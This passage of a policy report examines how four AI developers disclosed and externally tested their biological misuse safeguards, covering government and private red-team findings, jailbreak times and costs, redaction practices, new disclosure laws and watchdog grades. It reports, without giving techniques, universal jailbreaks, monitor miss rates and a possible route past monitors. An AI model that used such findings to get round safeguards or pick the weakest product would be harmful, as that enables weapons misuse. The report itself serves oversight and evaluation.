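A common format wouldn't ensure that companies reported accurately. In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries enforce security rules, RAND identified four necessary elements: capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. These elements would also matter for misuse safeguards. xAI's 1-in-20 rule was a clear requirement, but outsiders couldn't check whether Grok 4 met it, and xAI was free to drop it.

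## What outside testers reported about the safeguards

Outsiders tested the biological safeguards of at least two of the four developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2025. They found serious weaknesses at both, which the public learned about mostly from the companies themselves.

### Testers with more access than an attacker

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the deepest access. AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023. CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards institute. When CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST said it planned to work closely with AISI to give both companies feedback on safety improvements. The companies take part voluntarily.

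OpenAI and Anthropic both described the work on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, its internal policy on biological misuse and its monitors' private reasoning. It also switched off account bans for the testers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both institutes, including safeguards reports, records of known weaknesses and live classifier scores.

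A real attacker would not have this access. It helps testers find flaws faster, so an attacker without it would probably need much longer than they did.

Three private groups also tested OpenAI's models: FAR.AI, Microsoft's AI red team, and Gray Swan, which runs a platform where people compete to attack models.

Two of the other outside results in OpenAI's documents do not show whether the biological safeguards work. SecureBio measured what ChatGPT agent could do in biology with its refusals removed. CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take over a user's session with the agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

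### What OpenAI reported

| Product | Tester | Effort | Result, as OpenAI reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | AISI | Four rounds of attack and repair | Seven universal attacks, all patched |
| ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial weaknesses, none of which got past every layer |
| GPT-5 | AISI | Not given | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which got past every layer |
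| GPT-5, through the API | FAR.AI | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses, and a possible way past the monitors that made the answers much worse |
| GPT-5 | Gray Swan participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 successful reports, or 0.98% of attempts |

The seven attacks came from tests that began on o3 with an older set of safeguards, and they later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI said it had patched all seven and would send the updated system back for more testing. At launch, the testers who found the attacks had not publicly confirmed that the patches worked.

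When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI was still patching the jailbreak that got past every layer of its safeguards, but it argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered numerous flags and eventually been banned. This is plausible, but AISI tested with bans turned off, so its results can't show whether a ban would have come in time.

By September, AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by fixing its enforcement or retraining its classifiers. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end of testing a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. OpenAI didn't say how many hours such an attack took, a figure that would have made the improvement measurable.

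FAR.AI concluded that ChatGPT agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way, but warned that the product relied heavily on one kind of monitoring, which could become a single point of failure. After FAR.AI tested GPT-5, OpenAI said it would strengthen parts of the system once the model was released, and that its discussion of remaining risks covered any weaknesses it hadn't addressed. That discussion lists only broad topics, such as unclear policy boundaries and the difficulty of identifying API users, so readers can't tell which of FAR.AI's findings were unresolved.

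The Gray Swan result is the most useful for judging the monitor. OpenAI sorted the successful reports into six types, checked ten examples of each, and judged that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It said the other two were grading errors, which leaves no misses among 58 real cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the monitor could still miss up to about 5% of such attacks, with 95% confidence. The monitor had missed 16% in OpenAI's own test, which was deliberately harder.

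Microsoft's team judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 on a group of severe risks that included help with CBRN weapons. It found that tailored attacks occasionally succeeded but took a lot of effort. OpenAI did not publish a separate biology result from Microsoft.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic said more than OpenAI about the kinds of weakness the institutes found, but gave no numbers. AISI and CAISI tested several versions of its classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found flaws before and after release. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of just patching the attack. The testers had recently found another with an automated system, and Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve the safeguards when it wrote the post.

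Anthropic didn't say how many universal jailbreaks the institutes found, how long each took to find, or how long the flaws went unfixed after release. The last figure would have been especially useful because Anthropic's case for its safeguards depends on quick repairs. A flaw that required a new architecture presumably took longer to fix than most.

### What is missing for Google and xAI

In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google mentioned external red-teaming of its safeguards but didn't say who the testers were, how long they spent or what they found. It also wrote that outside evaluations had "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and mitigating risk. But the chemical and biological evaluations it described measured how useful the model would be to an attacker, so they can't show whether the safeguards would stop one.

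AISI tested Gemini 2.5 after its release, but neither AISI nor Google DeepMind published a result for the biological safeguards. In December 2025, AISI announced a research agreement with the company.

xAI reported no outside test of Grok 4's biological safeguards, and no findings from the evaluators who later tested Grok 4.20's refusals. Google and xAI therefore disclosed fewer flaws than Anthropic and OpenAI, but this tells us nothing about how many flaws their systems had.

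### Who controlled the wording

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote nearly everything the public can read about AISI's and CAISI's 2025 tests of the two companies' biological safeguards. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had in-depth access and refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST did the same for CAISI.

The institutes had been more independent in late 2024, when they themselves published joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By late October 2026, AISI's blog listed many reports on named models, mostly about hacking or unintended model behavior, but none devoted to biological safeguards.

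Caution about publishing test findings is reasonable, because details could help attackers and a company that expects embarrassing publicity may stop sharing its systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed some unflattering findings, and there is no sign that either misreported them, but a company that writes the account can choose which numbers to leave out.

AISI has shown that it can publish a result without describing the attack. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a universal jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem. A similar statement about biological safeguards would give an attacker very little help.

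### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best independent figures on biological safeguards come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, but it didn't name the models.

AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the earlier system's biological safeguards using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, though a novice could also use one that an expert had made public.

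The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as an increase "between model generations". The figure compares only two systems, and AISI didn't say whether they came from the same developer, so it may not show the general trend that phrase implies. AISI stressed that progress had been uneven. Some very recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break.

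Protection within a single model also varied by type of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found that, even within one category, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack. Across the models in a public competition, differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributed strong safeguards mainly to how much effort a company had put into them.

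These times measure how long it took to make a model comply, not how much danger resulted. AISI said its universal jailbreaks generally produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But it cautioned that the compliance scores in its comparison don't show whether the information was correct or whether a novice could use it.

### A price for each developer's model

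In July 2026 FAR.AI published a comparison of the four developers that the 2025 documents didn't allow. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results of running the same automated attacks on one model from each developer. It estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The subjects included chemical and biological weapons as well as hacking.

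| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| xAI: Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every subject |

Two weeks earlier, xAI had reported that Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests. Both results can be true, because xAI published no biology result under jailbreaks. Anyone who relied on xAI's figure alone would have judged the model much too favourably.

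GPT-5.6 Sol itself had refused only 5.8% of OpenAI's tailored jailbreaks on high-risk biology, so its good result here is probably mostly due to the monitors, assuming FAR.AI tested it with them on.

FAR.AI called its results a floor, not a certificate of safety. It tried a representative set of attacks, held some back, and assumed an attacker making little effort. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI had also tested OpenAI's safeguards the year before, so OpenAI may already have fixed some of the weaknesses the new tools test for. Even so, differences in method are too small to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

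### How to read a flaw that testers find every time

AISI found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them before launch. A company that invites skilled attackers and publishes what they find deserves more trust than one that reports nothing. The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is also progress, at least for the better of the two systems.

But the testers kept finding flaws that the developers' own tests had missed. Figures such as Anthropic's 99.7% and OpenAI's 83.8% cover only attacks the company already had, and AISI found new ones on every system it tested. These percentages are best treated as upper bounds on how well the safeguards work against an expert with time to develop a new attack, but not against a novice, who may do worse than the jailbreaks in the test set and will probably attract attention while trying.

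Knowing how many of the same flaws different testers found would help estimate how many remain, which the number found doesn't show by itself. Suppose two teams work independently and each finds seven flaws. If six are the same, there are probably only about eight in total, but if only one is the same, there are probably closer to fifty. This method is rough and tends to underestimate the total because some flaws are harder to find than others. OpenAI had AISI, FAR.AI and its own red-teamers attack the same products, so it may well have the data for such an estimate, but it hasn't published one.

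AISI repeatedly retested OpenAI's biological safeguards as the company changed them. But it couldn't check the final version of GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards, so it couldn't say whether the flaw it had found was gone.

### Access that a company can withdraw

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access, although comparable American organisations did get access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said that Anthropic gave no public explanation. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

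The immediate risk was limited because only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic had also relaxed its safeguards for them. AISI could test the model later, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that AISI had missed the chance to test it before launch, while Anthropic could still change the safeguards.

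## What was withheld, the reasons given, and what the law allows

OpenAI let AISI read its private policies and its monitors' reasoning, but the public had only the published documents. All four developers left part of their evidence out of these documents, and they differed a lot in how openly they said so and whether they explained why.

### What each developer kept back

Anthropic labelled its safeguards report a "redacted version" at the start. It said the internal version has more detail on proprietary matters, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining. This notice covers the whole report, and the text rarely shows where Anthropic cut something. An appendix that goes through the ASL-3 criteria one by one is more specific. Anthropic offered no evidence under two of the criteria, keeping details of its threat models "internal only" and withholding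 its documentation on other companies' platforms "for confidentiality reasons".

OpenAI described the safeguards part of the ChatGPT agent card as a "public summary of our internal Safeguards Report". It wrote that the internal report has details "not suitable for public disclosure (such as information potentially useful to attackers)". Usefulness to attackers is only given as an example, so OpenAI may have had other reasons for withholding details. The Safety Advisory Group relied on the internal report when it found the safeguards sufficient, so the public saw less evidence than the group did. OpenAI also introduced its tests as "select results" without explaining how it selected them.

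In the Gemini 2.5 Deep Think card, Google wrote that it was not disclosing its threat models "to prevent misuse". It gave no reason for keeping its safety case internal, publishing no results from attacks on its safeguards, or describing its outside testers only as "specialist independent groups".

In its August framework, xAI reserved the right to redact its publications to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. It said it "may" give full versions to vetted red teams or government agencies, but didn't say whether it had done so. xAI left out of the Grok 4 card how often its biology and chemistry filters failed, and marked nothing in the card as redacted.

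| Reason given | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could help attackers | Unspecified parts of the safeguards report | Unspecified parts of the internal report | Threat models | General right to redact, with no item named |
| Commercial secrecy or confidentiality | Proprietary information; documentation on other companies' platforms | None | None | General right to redact, with no item named |
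| Unfinished analysis | Preliminary analyses | None | None | None |
| No specific reason | Threat models; the calculation behind "1 day out of 5–10" | Results beyond those selected; rate of wrongful blocking; time taken to close accounts | Safety case; results of attacks on the safeguards; names of outside testers | Filter miss rates; result under the 1-in-20 rule; most security controls |

Anthropic's threat models are in the last row because the appendix gives no reason for withholding them, though the opening notice suggests concern about attackers. Some of the other items in that row may be missing because they don't exist, such as figures a company never calculated.

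### Which details would help an attacker

The case for secrecy is strongest for detailed threat models. OpenAI built a repository of dozens of tactics, techniques and practices, arranged by the stages of making a weapon, and publishing it would come close to publishing instructions for making one.

There is also a strong case for withholding the exact wording of a filter's policy. OpenAI reported that access to its policy text and its monitors' reasoning made it easier for AISI to find weaknesses than it would be for malicious users. This is direct evidence that keeping both private gives some protection.

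It gets weaker as the information becomes more general.

| Information | What an attacker could do with it | Who published something like it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed threat models | Learn which stages are hardest and how others get past them | Nobody; xAI published an outline |
| Exact filter policy | Word questions so that they fall just outside it | Nobody, for biology |
| Broad subjects that filters cover | Look for subjects left out | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
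| Miss rate for one type of attack | Decide which type to try first | xAI, in November |
| Usual time to fix a jailbreak | Estimate how long a jailbreak will last | Anthropic |
| Overall miss rate | Choose the weakest product | Anthropic and OpenAI; xAI, in November |
| Number of testers and hours spent | Very little | Anthropic and OpenAI |

Publishing an overall miss rate informs customers and legislators much more than it informs attackers. An attacker choosing between products can make some use of the figure, but can also find a weak product by trying several. Customers and legislators have no comparable way to find out which products are weak.

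A miss rate for a particular type of attack is more sensitive than an overall rate because attackers can use it to decide where to start. xAI nevertheless reported in November 2025 that its new filter missed 20% of restricted biology requests that used prompt injection. Prompt injection covers so many techniques that this number gives attackers little practical help. Since xAI published this rate, it is hard to see why an overall figure for Grok 4's filters would have been too dangerous to publish three months earlier, and xAI never claimed that it was.

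Disclosing how many people tested the safeguards, and for how long, is even safer. Anthropic disclosed that the four people who answered every question in its public challenge needed an average of 50 hours, a figure more likely to discourage an amateur than to help one. Google could have disclosed the number of testers and their hours for Deep Think without revealing anything about the attacks themselves.

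Security controls follow the same pattern. A map of a company's network would help a thief, but the names of common controls would not, because any competent thief would already assume they were in place. In its December 2025 framework, xAI listed three such controls that it had not mentioned in August: encryption of the model weights, role-based access, and real-time monitoring.

### Commercial secrecy and unfinished analysis

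A competitor could save time and money by copying a good classifier's training data or detailed design. But Anthropic had already published how it builds its classifiers and how much computing power they need, so commercial secrecy can't justify withholding much about how well they work. None of the four developers gave commercial secrecy as the reason for withholding a particular safety result.

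Anthropic had a better case for withholding details about other companies' platforms, since its contracts may forbid it to describe a partner's systems. These details still matter because an attacker can choose the platform with the weakest monitoring. Anthropic could have listed the safeguards that run on every platform without naming a partner or describing the technical arrangements.

Withholding unfinished analysis is reasonable when early results might change and readers might treat them as final. But Anthropic was using its analysis to decide whether to release a model, and an analysis reliable enough to influence that decision is usually reliable enough to publish with a warning. Anthropic published its 24-person jailbreak trial this way, in an appendix headed "Preliminary Results". Google also published interim findings from its outside testers.

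This reason also stops applying once the analysis is finished. Anthropic set no date for publishing the missing analyses. When Google completed the one it had left open in August 2025, it published only the conclusion.

### Marked redactions and silent omissions

If a developer says it measured its filter's miss rate but is withholding the result to avoid helping attackers, readers know that a test exists. They can treat the result as unknown, judge whether the reason is plausible, and ask whether anyone outside the company has seen the result.

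If a developer doesn't mention a miss rate, readers can't tell whether it skipped the test, got a bad result, or got a good result and didn't think to include it. These possibilities would justify very different levels of trust. Many readers won't notice the omission, so they won't adjust their trust to account for it.

Omitting test results without saying so can also bias the results that are published. Suppose a filter catches 85% of dangerous requests, and its developer runs ten tests of 100 requests each. The results will vary by a few percentage points through chance alone. If the developer publishes only the best three, they will average about 89%, and readers can correct for this only if they know there were ten tests. Leaving out the hardest tests could distort the results much more.

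OpenAI's phrase "select results" at least shows that other results exist, though not how many. There is little sign that OpenAI published only flattering ones, since it disclosed that a monitor missed 16% of dangerous content and that AISI found seven universal attacks. Anthropic's opening notice similarly states that material is missing, but in most places readers can't tell what.

xAI's general right to redact is less useful to readers because it doesn't show whether the company has used it. The missing results for Grok 4's filters could be a redaction, an oversight or a test that xAI never ran.

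Developers could solve most of this at little risk by listing every test they ran on their safeguards and giving either the result or the reason for withholding it.

### Rules adopted in 2025

During 2025, the European Union, California and New York all adopted rules on what developers of advanced models must disclose.

| Rule | What must be published | What may be left out | Who receives the full text | Status in December 2026 |
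|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Summaries of the safety framework and of a report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but the law behind it has been enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The framework, and a transparency report by the time of release | Information whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | No agency automatically | In force since 1 January 2026 |
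| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Almost the same as in California | The same as in California | No agency automatically | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU gives officials much more than the public, while the two American laws concentrate on what the public can read.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers them a way to show that they comply. Its part on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others.

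The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* explains that the Code's safety and security chapter concerns only the small number of companies whose models pose "systemic risk". The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in another way that they do.

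A signatory sends its safety framework to the AI Office, part of the Commission, within five business days of approving it. It also sends a report on each covered model by the time the model goes on the EU market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and describes its tests and safeguards. The AI Office can accept the report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and has sent an interim version. Companies can't redact the report unless national security law requires them to.

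The Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the company doesn't have to mark what it removed. A summary can therefore comply with the Code and still have the kind of unmarked omissions that make the 2025 documents hard to interpret.

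The Code's transparency chapter, which xAI didn't sign, covers more basic documentation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must keep that documentation for at least ten years and give the AI Office the latest version on request. The chapter recommends, but doesn't require, making the documentation public.

The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

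### California's SB 53

The governor of California signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main safety duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially changed model. A system card meets this requirement if it summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developer took to follow its framework.

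SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help with a CBRN weapon but excludes risks from information that is already public in a "substantially similar form". Like xAI's similar exception, this exclusion could fail to cover the danger of a model that combines scattered facts.

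Developers may redact their documents only when a ground listed in the table makes it necessary. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose. They must also keep the redacted information for five years. Of the three texts, this one has the clearest rule against unexplained redactions.

But the law does little to stop developers from leaving things out without saying so. It requires summaries, which always omit some details. A developer could probably comply without publishing any figures on how often its safeguards fail, and it wouldn't have to mark that gap as a redaction.

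No state agency automatically sees what a developer has redacted. California's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of risk assessments, but they concern a company's internal use of its own models, not the safeguards on products it sells. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery.

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. For a company just large enough to face the full set of duties, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity might matter more.

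The law also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule was in force in June 2026, when xAI dropped its 1-in-20 limit on how often a model may answer restricted questions. That change would be hard to call immaterial.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York first planned to give officials much more access. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the December 2025 version of the act required large developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the findings, with appropriate redactions.

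The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then repealed the original act's provisions and replaced them with a text close to California's. The new sections on transparency and reporting contain neither the audit nor the officials' access to unredacted protocols. The redaction clause is almost identical to the one in SB 53, including the duty to describe and justify redactions.

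This made a developer's claims substantially harder to check. An auditor could have compared the company's practices with its protocol, and the attorney general could have read the redacted text to judge whether the redaction was necessary. Under the final version, the developer gives the public its reason for a redaction, but no official routinely checks whether that reason is valid.

New York kept a few terms that are stricter than California's. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" risks and safeguards, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

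Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make detailed rules. If it defines the phrase "in detail", New York could have a noticeably stricter law than California. Companies don't have to comply with any of the law until January 2027.

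### How the 2025 documents would have fared

None of these rules applied when the four developers released Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. All four came out before the AI Act's duties began, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before then into compliance. SB 53 had not yet become law. Comparing the 2025 documents with these rules can show what the rules would have changed, but it can't show that a developer broke them.

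The exercise also assumes that the American laws would have covered all four models. None of the developers disclosed in these documents how much computing power it used to train its model, so outsiders can't check which models exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

xAI would have had the most obvious problem under SB 53. Its card came 42 days after Grok 4, and the law requires a report by the time of release. The other three developers published their documents on the day they released these models.

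Google would have had more trouble complying with SB 53 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it published no model card with the experimental release in March. The law exempts sharing a model with outsiders when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, but that exemption would be very hard to apply to a model open to all of Google's free users.

The largest gap in content is again in the Grok 4 card, where xAI gave no result under its 1-in-20 rule. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the results of assessments made under their frameworks, which would arguably include that one. xAI might have claimed a right to redact the number, but it would then have had to say so and explain why.

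Two of Anthropic's reasons for its redactions don't clearly fit SB 53. The law doesn't list unfinished analysis as a permitted ground. It doesn't list confidentiality about partners' platforms either, unless the information is also Anthropic's own trade secret or falls under another ground such as cybersecurity. Anthropic could have avoided the issue by publishing a short summary instead of a long redacted report, because the law requires more explanation from a company that shows its redactions than from one that writes less.

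OpenAI and Google would probably have met the American requirements with few changes. OpenAI said it withheld details mainly because they could help attackers, which fits the public safety ground for withholding information. Google would have had to state how far outside evaluators were involved, which it roughly did, but SB 53 wouldn't have required it to name them. Google could still have kept the safety case private and published no evidence that Deep Think's safeguards worked.

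The EU Code would have changed more, though mostly out of public view. The AI Office would have received unredacted reports on how each company analysed the risks and why it thought its safeguards were good enough, including much of what it withheld from the public. xAI's report on Grok 4 would have been due on 9 July, or by 30 July with the longest extension. The public summaries might have looked much the same as the documents the companies chose to publish.

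SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements could also have mattered, because some of the companies' claims went further than their published evidence, such as OpenAI's claim that users "cannot cause severe harm" and xAI's claim about stopping non-state thieves. The law protects reasonable statements made in good faith. OpenAI could have pointed to its caveats in the same card, but an investigator would have needed xAI's internal records to judge whether its claim was reasonable.

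## How watchdog scorecards rated the disclosures

Non-profits, a university group and one independent researcher graded the four developers, mostly on their safety work as a whole. Misuse safeguards make up a small part of most of these scores. No government has published grades for the misuse safeguards that the developers described in 2025.

### How each scorecard works

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone, and started it without funding or ties to any organisation. He listed actions companies could take against extreme risks, scored each company on them, and combined the scores using weights he chose. In the July scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025) gave 27% of the weight to risk assessment, 21% to preventing models from scheming against their developers, and 12% to misuse prevention. Research, security, information sharing and planning made up the rest. Stein-Perlman called the scores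 and weights largely judgment calls. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

He also built a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine the tests that companies used to judge whether their models were dangerous. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), he wrote that he knew of almost no other analysis of this kind and hoped to cover safeguards too.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, has a more formal process. Its staff collect public documents, press reports and benchmark results, and send each company a survey. Outside experts then grade the companies from A+ to F in six areas, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute averages the experts' grades within each area, then averages the areas. Six experts took part in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*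 (2025), eight in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and seven in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks on how each company identifies risks, sets thresholds, plans protections and assigns responsibility. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's assessment for the safety frameworks section of its Summer 2025 index. In later editions it kept SaferAI's criteria but had its own panel do the scoring. The two groups released their studies on the same day in July 2025, and Perrigo (2025) reported that the studies found "unacceptable" risk management at the leading companies.

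The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether companies keep their promises, including those they made in Seoul. Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that the group noticed xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. Anyone can verify whether a company met a deadline, but the document it publishes on time may still be very poor.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), awards points for disclosing specific facts. In CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, for example, xAI got no point for web crawling because it hadn't named its crawler or explained how websites could opt out. A company can earn that point whether its crawling practices are good or bad. That is reasonable for a transparency index, but the scores can't show whether a safeguard works.

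### The grades

The first four rows of the table are overall grades. The others are the scores that come closest to covering misuse safeguards.

| Scorecard | What it grades | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2025 | Overall | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Future of Life Institute, Winter 2025 | Overall | C+ | C+ | C | D |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | Overall | C+ | C | C | F |
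| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Overall | 27% | 17% | 21% | 3% |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2025 | Safety frameworks, using SaferAI's assessment | C | C | D+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | B | B | C+ | D |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Misuse prevention | 12% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Stein-Perlman, final version, September 2025 | Misuse prevention | 14% | 9% | 4% | 1% |

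Anthropic ranks first or ties for first in every row, and xAI ranks last or ties for last. The graders disagreed mainly about OpenAI and Google. AI Lab Watch ranked Google above OpenAI overall, while the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI higher in all three editions.

The institute stopped collecting evidence for its Summer 2025 edition on 24 June, after Anthropic had published its ASL-3 reports but before the other three companies had described any safeguards for a model that might be dangerous. That edition therefore can't show how the four compared on those safeguards.

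The Winter edition used evidence up to 8 November but assessed only one flagship model per company. For Google, that was Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google had described its CBRN safeguards in the card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. xAI's F in the 2026 edition was based on evidence up to 3 June, before xAI dropped its 1-in-20 rule and reported how well Grok 4.5 refused dangerous requests.

### How much of each grade concerns misuse

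In AI Lab Watch's July scorecard, misuse prevention contributed only about 1.4 of Anthropic's 27 points, 0.6 of OpenAI's 17 and 0.5 of Google's 21. Google scored higher than OpenAI overall mainly because it did better on planning, safety research and preparing for scheming models. About three-quarters of xAI's three points came from information sharing.

The misuse scores are more useful on their own. OpenAI's rose from 5% to 9% between July and September, after it published the cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Google's stayed at 4%, even though the Deep Think card came out in that period. All four scores are very low, partly because Stein-Perlman assessed how well companies had prepared to prevent catastrophic misuse, which is a harder test than whether their current safeguards were adequate.

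The Future of Life Institute does not grade misuse safeguards separately, but considers the evidence under several areas. Bug bounties and trials with human participants count towards risk assessment, resistance to jailbreaks towards current harms, and planned protections towards safety frameworks. In 2026, the institute listed Anthropic's classifiers among efforts on existential safety, which its reviewers judged "entirely inadequate". That judgment concerned preparations for AI beyond human control, not how well the classifiers block questions about weapons.

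A company's overall score can also fall even when its disclosure improves. xAI got zero for risk assessment in Summer 2025 and a D that winter, after it published a model card for Grok 4. Its overall score still fell slightly, from 1.23 to 1.17, because it did worse in other areas, including current harms.

### AI Lab Watch on the older safety claims

AI Lab Watch's written criticism is more useful than its percentages. Before Stein-Perlman judged the new safeguards, he criticised the older argument that models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025), he complained that companies reported strong test results and then concluded that their models were safe, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

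He gave an example from each of the three companies that published detailed results:

- OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was losing its value. OpenAI still placed o3 below its High threshold, without saying what result would have changed its mind.
- Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't get a user through every key bottleneck. It gave no human scores for comparison, so readers couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe despite being stronger.
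- Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4. This didn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. He also called two of Anthropic's pass marks "absurd", including the one for its trial of weapons planning.

Stein-Perlman also complained that companies often tested models in ways that understated their abilities, for instance by withholding tools or allowing only one attempt. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it counted several attempts. Meta's score on one set of hacking tests rose from 5% to 100% when outside researchers repeated them more carefully. He acknowledged picking striking examples, and neither concerns biology, but they show how large such errors can be.

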